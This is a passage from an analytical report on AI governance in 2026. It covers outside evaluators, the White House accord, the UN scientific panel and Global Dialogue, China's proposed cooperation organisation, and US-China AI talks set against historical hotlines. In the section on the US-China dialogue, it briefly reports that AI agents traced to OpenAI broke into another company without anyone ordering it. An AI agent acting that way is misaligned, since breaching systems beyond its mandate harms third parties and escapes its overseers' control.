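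METR was free to state its main conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy had already been crossed. An outside evaluator can thus publicly challenge a company's reading of its own threshold but cannot make the company act on the challenge.

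Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions. Funding is less of a problem for METR, which relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Other evaluators may find it harder to stay independent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model.

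The short contracts make continued access uncertain. Apollo's four-month contract ends in mid-March 2027 if it started when OpenAI announced the programme, and Transluce's six-week contract ends much sooner. A renewal after an unfavourable report would be better evidence that the practice can last than the first announcements are.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. The accord is a single page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control:

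- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not reach;
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the company's compliance.

The accord covers companies that had not joined the September pledge, such as Meta and Nvidia, and it assigns responsibility to directors as well as safety staff. But an external auditor can be much less intrusive than an evaluator with an employee's access. All six companies are also American, so foreign competitors have promised nothing in return.

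Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In October he announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around early February 2027. It gives the accord a contact point in government but does not inspect the companies.

The first follow-up meeting took place on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials and company representatives had agreed on a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have the board committee meet. The timetable suggests that some companies still had no auditor or internal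 team more than two months after signing.

The accord has a government that called a second meeting and set deadlines, which the Seoul commitments lacked after the Paris summit, but it states no penalty for missing a deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the signing that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Until the framework is binding, a company without an auditor on 1 January mainly risks embarrassment, and only if the White House or the company makes the lapse public.

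## The United Nations panel and dialogue, and China's AI organisation

The White House accord covers six companies from one country, while the UN invited all countries to take part in its work on AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and both had begun work by July 2026. In July 2026, 29 countries also signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai.

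### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The two UN bodies began as recommendations from an advisory group that Guterres convened in 2023. Member states accepted the recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology adopted in September 2024 (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution covers only non-military AI, so autonomous weapons remain a matter for the CCW.

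| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs on single topics | A meeting of up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Participants | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with at most two from any country or employer | All UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society |
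| Appointment | The Secretary-General recommends a list after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members | The Assembly's president names two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
| Term | Three years for each member | Every year, but with places fixed only for 2026 and 2027 |
| Funding | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | The same |
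| Secretariat | Support from existing UN staff | The same; four UN agencies and offices now share the work |

The Assembly gave neither body new money. It told donors that their contributions would be public. For the first Dialogue, a meeting open to 193 countries, the United Nations' *FAQ* names only four donors that helped people from developing countries take part: the Slovak foreign ministry, two German political foundations and the ASEAN Foundation.

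The Dialogue's staff come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office. Because all four would exist without the Dialogue, it was quick and cheap to start. But running it is a sideline for most of them, and departments facing budget cuts usually cut sidelines first.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants in a closed discussion in July 2026 saw an imbalance, because the panel has a three-year remit while the Dialogue can meet only once more.

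The resolution only partly supports this. The three-year term applies to the panel's members, not to the panel itself. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually" and set no end date. Under the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly "may" use its review of the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, to decide whether both bodies' terms of reference continue. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

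The panel would be better placed in that case, because its members are appointed until February 2029, whereas somebody would need to choose a date and a city for the Dialogue. However, the Dialogue does not expire after its second session, and the appointments do not guarantee that the panel will last until 2029.

The consensus of August 2025 did not hold in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on Guterres's list of 40 experts. According to the official United Nations record, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach", but US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. Uruguay, speaking for the main bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had to be a vote.

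The American objection did not stop the panel because the Assembly can appoint members by majority vote. The CCW decides by consensus, so the same objection would have blocked the panel there.

### The panel's first report

More than 2,600 people competed for the 40 seats. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, both publicly supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists members from both leading AI powers, including Martha Palmer of the United States and Jian Wang of China, so the US vote did not prevent American scientists from joining.

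The panel published the report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took up their posts. Tanner and colleagues summarise the main findings:

- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent.
- The amount of software work that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind.
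- Chatbots that flatter and agree with their users have links to severe mental health harms.
- Countries fall behind in AI because they lack the infrastructure, skills and public institutions to influence its development, and not only because they lack access to products.

The panel also said that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

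Specialists already knew most of this. The report is more useful to a ministry without its own AI institute, which can now cite a UN source instead of an American company or a foreign government. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said at the launch that the findings were now "impossible to set aside" (UN News, 2026). That seems optimistic, because governments have set aside a great deal of good science before.

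Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, saying that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, also describes their refusal as a way to protect the panel. They had little choice, because the mandate rules out prescriptive reports. Technical recommendations are hard to keep separate from policy, though. In September the panel recommended technical safeguards for AI agents, but a government that required them would be making policy.

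The yearly schedule is a more practical weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the schedules of the UN-backed climate panel, which takes six to seven years over each assessment, and the biodiversity panel, which takes about three. Those longer schedules give outside experts time to review several drafts. An AI report that took six years would be useless, so the panel probably has to accept a higher risk of mistakes.

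Governments disagreed about the panel's independence while negotiating the resolution that set it up. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and more influence over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the resulting compromise, experts apply through an open call, but the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to the names that governments put forward, and governments then vote on his list.

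A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden responded with *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel's value rests on its independence, and that the panel has not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates that independence.

Candidates for the panel must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated and keep the information up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish it. The resolution does require publication of donations. Outsiders can therefore find out who paid for a delegate's flight to Geneva, but may not be able to find out whether a panel member advises an AI company. This does not show that any member is biased.

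The overlap with other projects is a milder concern. Participants in the July discussion saw the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report reaching similar conclusions, including that developers lack good ways to measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

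### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and the UN counted delegations from 163 of them. It counted over 3,000 participants, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

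Guterres later claimed that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to UN News. This cannot be literally true, because 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier, which leaves at most 103 UN members that had not. But for dozens of governments, the Geneva meeting may well have been the first on AI at which they had the same standing as every other country.

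The United States had voted against the panel but took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Sending an adviser let the government stay informed with little effort and without endorsing the process. The EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

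Attendance also cost little because nobody had to agree to anything. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, and each session ends with a summary by its co-chairs, who in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
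- Closing the gaps between countries will take sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

It is hard to imagine any government rejecting these. None concerns how capable a model may become before somebody has to intervene, and the session did not produce the document on red lines that campaigners had wanted.

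The consultation before the session drew 1,532 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop, use and oversee AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

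The submissions were not a representative sample, since people chose whether to write. Civil society groups sent the largest share, and more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The governments' ranking is still easy to believe. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU figures showing that more than 150 countries have none of the large computing hubs that AI companies depend on, so their governments have no such industry to slow down.

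Some of them have also distrusted the word "safety". Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Compact negotiations, told Goldberg that developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them the technology. She now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety and risk management.

The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests. Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported. A government that receives a warning about a dangerous system needs people who can act on it. According to the panel's brief of November 2026, AI models can also be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, which a laboratory testing in English would miss. But the groups are still split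 on the kind of safety that requires a developer in California to delay a model, because better testing in Barbados would not bring that about.

Camelli and de Mooij had hoped for much more from the dialogue. In January 2026 they proposed that its first two sessions produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate. The first annex would set out a common way to test frontier models, shared categories of risk, and rules on what developers must disclose. They warned that the Geneva session should not become two days of scripted national statements. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe found it abstract and high-level, though several others called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance.

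### The next session and Guterres's proposal

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. The appointment was routine, which is encouraging because the AI summits still have to find a volunteer for each meeting.

The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors. The resolution requires them to hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Compact. This is the closest either UN body has come to a negotiation. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), so delegates should have fuller evidence to discuss.

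Guterres called for a framework on AI risks at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, which drew more than 250 representatives of governments, companies and other organisations, Xinhua reported. The framework, which he wants within a year, would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". He also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that others can learn from them.

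The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Gill said the framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing and managing risk. This is hard to combine with independent oversight, because if every government adapts the framework to its own system, the United States can decide how much oversight American developers receive. Guterres also did not say who the independent overseers would be or how they would get access to a model.

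Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a small country should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency, and said that this should be a condition of buying them. Like Macron's proposal on market access, the condition relies on a power that governments already have over sellers. The switch would protect the buyer's own systems but would not stop the model from running elsewhere.

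Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that governments had not yet chosen Guterres's successor when he spoke in Bridgetown, about five weeks before the end of his term, and that he promised to advise that person to make AI a priority. Each permanent member of the Security Council, including the United States, can veto a candidate, so the next Secretary-General may be more cautious about AI than Guterres has been.

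The panel and the Dialogue should survive his departure, because their mandates come from the General Assembly and others have already appointed the people who will run them in 2027. An indifferent successor could still leave them short of staff. The Bridgetown framework is much more likely to lapse, since it is based on his call rather than a resolution. His one-year deadline falls in November 2027, during the session in which the Assembly is to review the Compact. That review would be an obvious place to take up the framework if a government is willing to sponsor it.

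His plans for capacity-building are further along. A UN-supported network he announced in Geneva had 27 centres in five regions by November, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). His global fund to pay for such work is still only a proposal.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, while the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting. A year after Li's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement at the next Shanghai conference. Shanghai is the provisional choice for the organization's headquarters.

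Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan that suggests what this might involve. The plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. As described, the organisation would be more like a development agency than an inspection body, although security could become a larger part of its work.

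After signing an organisation's founding agreement, governments usually have to ratify it at home, often with their parliaments' approval. The organisation normally comes into existence only when enough of them have done so and the agreement takes effect. The members then have to agree on who pays, who leads and how they will take decisions.

The 29 countries in the first signing make up 15 per cent of the UN's membership. The United States is unlikely to join them later. It voted against even a scientific panel that had no power to bind it, and it would have less influence in an organisation that China founded and hosts.

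The organisation could still last if enough countries ratify the agreement. Unlike the UN panel and Dialogue, it would have its own founding agreement and headquarters, and a rich host with a strong interest in its success. It would probably be the first AI body covered here to qualify for Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list of international organisations, most of which survived their first decade. The main danger is that it would depend heavily on one government's money and attention, as the International AI Safety Report does on Britain's.

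### Whether a second institution helps or divides

China presents itself as a champion of multilateral cooperation and works both inside and alongside the UN. It voted for the scientific panel, and at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026 a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative to pool the testing of AI models. A photograph published with *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) shows Guterres speaking at the opening of the Shanghai conference. Tanner and colleagues instead see an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

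The US government objects to international control of AI, whoever organises it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and exporting American AI to allies. In December 2025 the State Department launched its own international group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and critical minerals. Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including the EU, after its second summit in June 2026. At that summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

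Developing countries have asked mainly for a say and for money. At the vote on the panel, Uruguay recalled the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include them fairly. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up, told the Dialogue in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that commitments need financing and measurable progress. The UN can offer developing countries a say but little money. A government that wants computing power or training has good reason to see what Shanghai and Washington will offer, and may be able to accept help from both.

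A second institution probably strengthens capacity-building, because two rival suppliers are likely to provide poorer countries with more than a UN fund that does not exist yet. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025, so the field was already crowded. The ITU added another in July 2026, a commission of about 44 political leaders, UN officials and company executives.

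Shared limits on frontier AI, however, need the United States and China in the same agreement, and neither Pax Silica nor the Shanghai organisation is likely to include both. Camelli and de Mooij worry that a contest between major powers for influence over standards and institutions could harden the blocs. This could do the most harm in testing. China is outside the network of government AI institutes, which has spent two years trying to make its members' test results comparable. If the Shanghai organisation developed separate tests, a model could pass in one bloc and fail in the other, and each side could dismiss the other's result as political.

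## Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This was their second attempt at an official dialogue on AI, after the first produced a single meeting.

### Geneva, Lima and the gap that followed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and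 the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results as modest.

In August 2024 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, met Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. The Chinese press release indicated that a second round of AI talks would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but that round never took place.

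Biden and Xi reached their one substantive agreement in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been American policy since 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The statement is a single sentence that does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. It also does not cover software that detects missile launches or recommends responses, although a faulty recommendation could mislead the person making the decision.

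Biden left office two months later, and the Geneva channel did not continue under the next administration. Asia Society blames this on the channel being run by generalists who lacked technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. That is probably only part of the explanation, since a new president can drop his predecessor's talks whoever runs them. But an agency that regularly worked with a Chinese counterpart would have had a reason to argue for keeping the talks.

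### One dialogue with two names

The second attempt began in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. China announced that the summit had led to a new AI dialogue, but Washington issued no parallel statement. In *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) reported that by early September the two governments were planning talks for the middle of the month, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The Americans wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information. They also planned to raise their accusation that Chinese companies train models on the output of American models.

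*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington and focused on setting up the incident channel. It is unclear whether this was the planned AI dialogue or one item in wider talks. Trump and Xi met on 24 September, and each government then published a list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

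| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

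The American name uses "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use this term, but it does not appear in the Chinese list. Taken literally, the two names refer to different things, but both governments seem to mean the AI that companies are building now.

Neither government specified who would lead the dialogue, how often it would meet or when the channel would open, and these omissions matter more than the name. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident either. Both governments' lists refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, but neither identifies it.

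### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

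The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel.

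There is no public confirmation that a separate AI session took place, in Shenzhen or anywhere else that month. The presidents may have counted their own conversation as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the September wording. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that trade officials held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November and that China's commerce ministry announced it. A formal AI session would probably have been announced too.

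It is also unclear who would have led such a session for China. Vice Premier He Lifeng had met Bessent, his counterpart in the trade talks, to set up the channel. But Chen's sources also mentioned Ding Xuexiang, a more senior official who coordinates technology policy.

No one outside the two governments can tell whether the channel works. As of early December, neither side appears to have announced an opening date, named the office responsible for its end of the channel, or reported a test. There is also no public sign that they have exchanged testing practices.

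The main claims about Shenzhen came from the Americans after they returned home. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He then said, more narrowly, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone choosing its own target would break the first rule but might not count as a major action under the second. Neither government has published a text. The Lima statement was narrower but firmer, since both governments had published it.

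The timing was also awkward, because American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons that same week. An unwritten understanding between two presidents leaves their armed forces far more freedom than a protocol would.

Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". In September, he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

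### The chip rule and Trump's objection to global rules

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. American export controls already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, but some rented computing power from data centres abroad instead. The new rule restricts this remote access. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

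Bessent said the Treasury had drafted the rule with the National Security Council, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). Bessent is therefore asking China to cooperate on AI risks while working to limit its computing power. He sees no conflict between the two, and argues that the best protection against dangerous foreign AI is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Xi had told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

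The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the rule, which suggests that the relationship can withstand some friction over chips. But China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit that week and had strong reasons to avoid a public quarrel. The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thought Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks together while the United States kept its technological advantage. Beijing could accept that arrangement for warnings about incidents, which require little of it. It would have more trouble accepting limits on new models, because they might keep China in second place.

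Trump's opposition to global rules, which he voiced at the UN in September, narrows the dialogue further. After Xi's visit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the talks with China must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump does not appear to have repeated the objection in November, and it is compatible with guardrails that only he and Xi negotiate. China sometimes sides with the United States on global rules, and at a G20 meeting around the start of September it signed an American-backed agreement that discourages rules written specifically for AI.

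### The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link was never a telephone. It came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a short memorandum in Geneva, with an annex that set out the equipment:

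- a telegraph circuit, open at all hours, from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow;
- a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup;
- teleprinters at both ends, so that each side could send messages in its own language;
- coding tapes that each government would deliver through its embassy.

Each government was responsible for its own end of the line and for getting messages promptly to its leader. Messages were written rather than spoken, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. The hotline opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing. The AI channel reached the ten-week mark at the start of December, with no announcement that it was working.

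The memorandum was meant for "time of emergency", which it did not define, so an AI channel could also work without a definition of "incident". The two governments first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. A government might similarly use the AI channel to explain that an alarming event was not an attack.

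The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline in 1971 and fax machines in 1984, and the United States and Russia moved it to a computer network in 2008. Neither side had a clear duty to use the hotline until 1971, eight years after it was set up, when a separate agreement required each to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war.

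The hotline between Washington and Moscow survived the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan and the end of the Soviet Union. It required no meetings that an angry government could cancel, and each side paid its own operators, who tested the line around the clock. Cutting it would have made both countries less safe. Their leaders could keep it open without agreeing on anything else or approving of each other.

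A communication channel can last without being used. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the Russian and US presidents had a secure line but were not using it.

### US-China military channels

The United States and China also have emergency links, but with a worse record. In the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, their armed forces agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Their defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008.

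In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the US ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take his call. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime talks and two other military meetings because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. Three months later China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

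Godek and Elmgren nevertheless use the maritime agreement as a model for AI in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that the two countries can sustain talks with a narrow scope and a regular schedule if both sides find them useful. The agreement has lasted since 1998, but the talks stopped for more than a year and a half while encounters between the two armed forces were especially tense. A channel with that record would be of limited use for AI incidents.

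Beijing had a reason to treat these talks differently from how Moscow treated the hotline. China wants American ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast, and Chinese officials have long suspected that safety talks make it easier for American forces to come close. Cancelling the talks expressed displeasure and made American operations riskier.

An AI incident channel is more like the hotline, because either country could be the source of an incident or its victim. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. But if the Americans mainly use the dialogue to complain about Chinese hacking and the copying of American models, Beijing may come to see it as another concession it can withdraw. The September agreement also included a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication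 "as soon as possible", so Beijing may find it harder to keep the AI channel separate from military disputes.

### Will the AI dialogue last?

Both governments have practical reasons to keep talking. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that an American company's agents could break into another company without anyone ordering it, and the US government fears that future Chinese models will have similar abilities. A basic warning system could be two offices that answer at all hours. It would cost very little and would not require either country to slow down its developers.

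The two leaders have also endorsed the idea. According to Chen, Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks while preparing for the September summit. Trump's announcement of joint guardrails will make it slightly harder for American officials to ignore the subject, although he said at the same news conference that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins.

That support could disappear when either leader leaves power. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and earlier channels have fared poorly after a change of American president. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a twice-yearly dialogue on cybercrime with its own hotline. The first Trump administration replaced it in 2017 with a new dialogue, which appears to have met only once.

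Trade bargaining is a more immediate risk to the AI dialogue, which grew out of the trade negotiations. Bessent runs both, so the dialogue has a leader with access to the president. But the link also makes it easy for either side to withhold AI talks in a dispute over tariffs or chips. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

The dialogue has no known permanent staff, and a president's support does not by itself supply people equipped to run it. Bessent's staff is small, and the Treasury has little experience with AI. Most Americans who know how to test advanced models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which cannot block a model's release. Asia Society finds a similar gap in China, where several ministries have authority over AI but none is clearly in charge of assessing the most capable models.

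This gap would most affect the promised exchange of testing practices. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test is classified because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies can do, so they are unlikely to share it with China. Asia Society suggests starting with biological, radiological and nuclear risks, since neither country wants such weapons to spread to others. The US Department of Energy's laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, so the United States, at least, has experts it could send.

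Godek and Elmgren propose a standing group with technical subgroups. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set rules for notification and review each incident. The reviews could do the most to keep the talks going, because they would give officials something to discuss between summits. Officials would also need companies to tell them about incidents quickly. The US government could not have told Beijing who was behind the Hugging Face attack, even with a working hotline, until OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

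The incident channel is more likely to survive than the dialogue because it can remain in place for months without being used or requiring a meeting. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than four weeks before the trade truce expires.

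## How mandates, money and decision rules affect survival

The table below lists answers to the five questions from the opening section for each of the eight cases, as of early December 2026. Landmines and autonomous weapons have separate rows because their outcomes differ, and Pugwash and the AI scientists' dialogues have separate rows for the same reason.

| Case | Who convenes and pays | Mandate and expiry | US, China and AI companies | Work between meetings | Change of host or leader | Outcome so far |
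| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Non-profits, with donations | None; its own deadline is the end of 2026 | Individuals only | Workshops and lobbying | Not yet tested | No state sponsor |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Members; voluntary contributions fund its support unit | A treaty with no end date | Neither state joined | Mine clearance and the *Landmine Monitor* | Outlasted its founding governments, but five members gave notice in 2025 | Consolidated |
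| Autonomous weapons talks | CCW members | Renewed in November 2026 for two years | Both states | Chair's drafts | Survived several renewals | Stalled |
| Pugwash | Scientists, with donors and national academies | None | Scientists from both states, as individuals | National groups and workshops | Outlived its founders | Lasting, without a mandate |
| AI scientists' dialogues (IDAIS) | A small non-profit; donors unknown | None | Scientists and some company staff, as individuals | Occasional seminars | All four founders still involved | Active but young |
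| Nuclear Security Summits | The US president, then volunteer hosts | None; leaders ended the series in 2016 | Both states | National pledges and officials' meetings | Survived three changes of host; ended before Obama left | Ended, partly absorbed |
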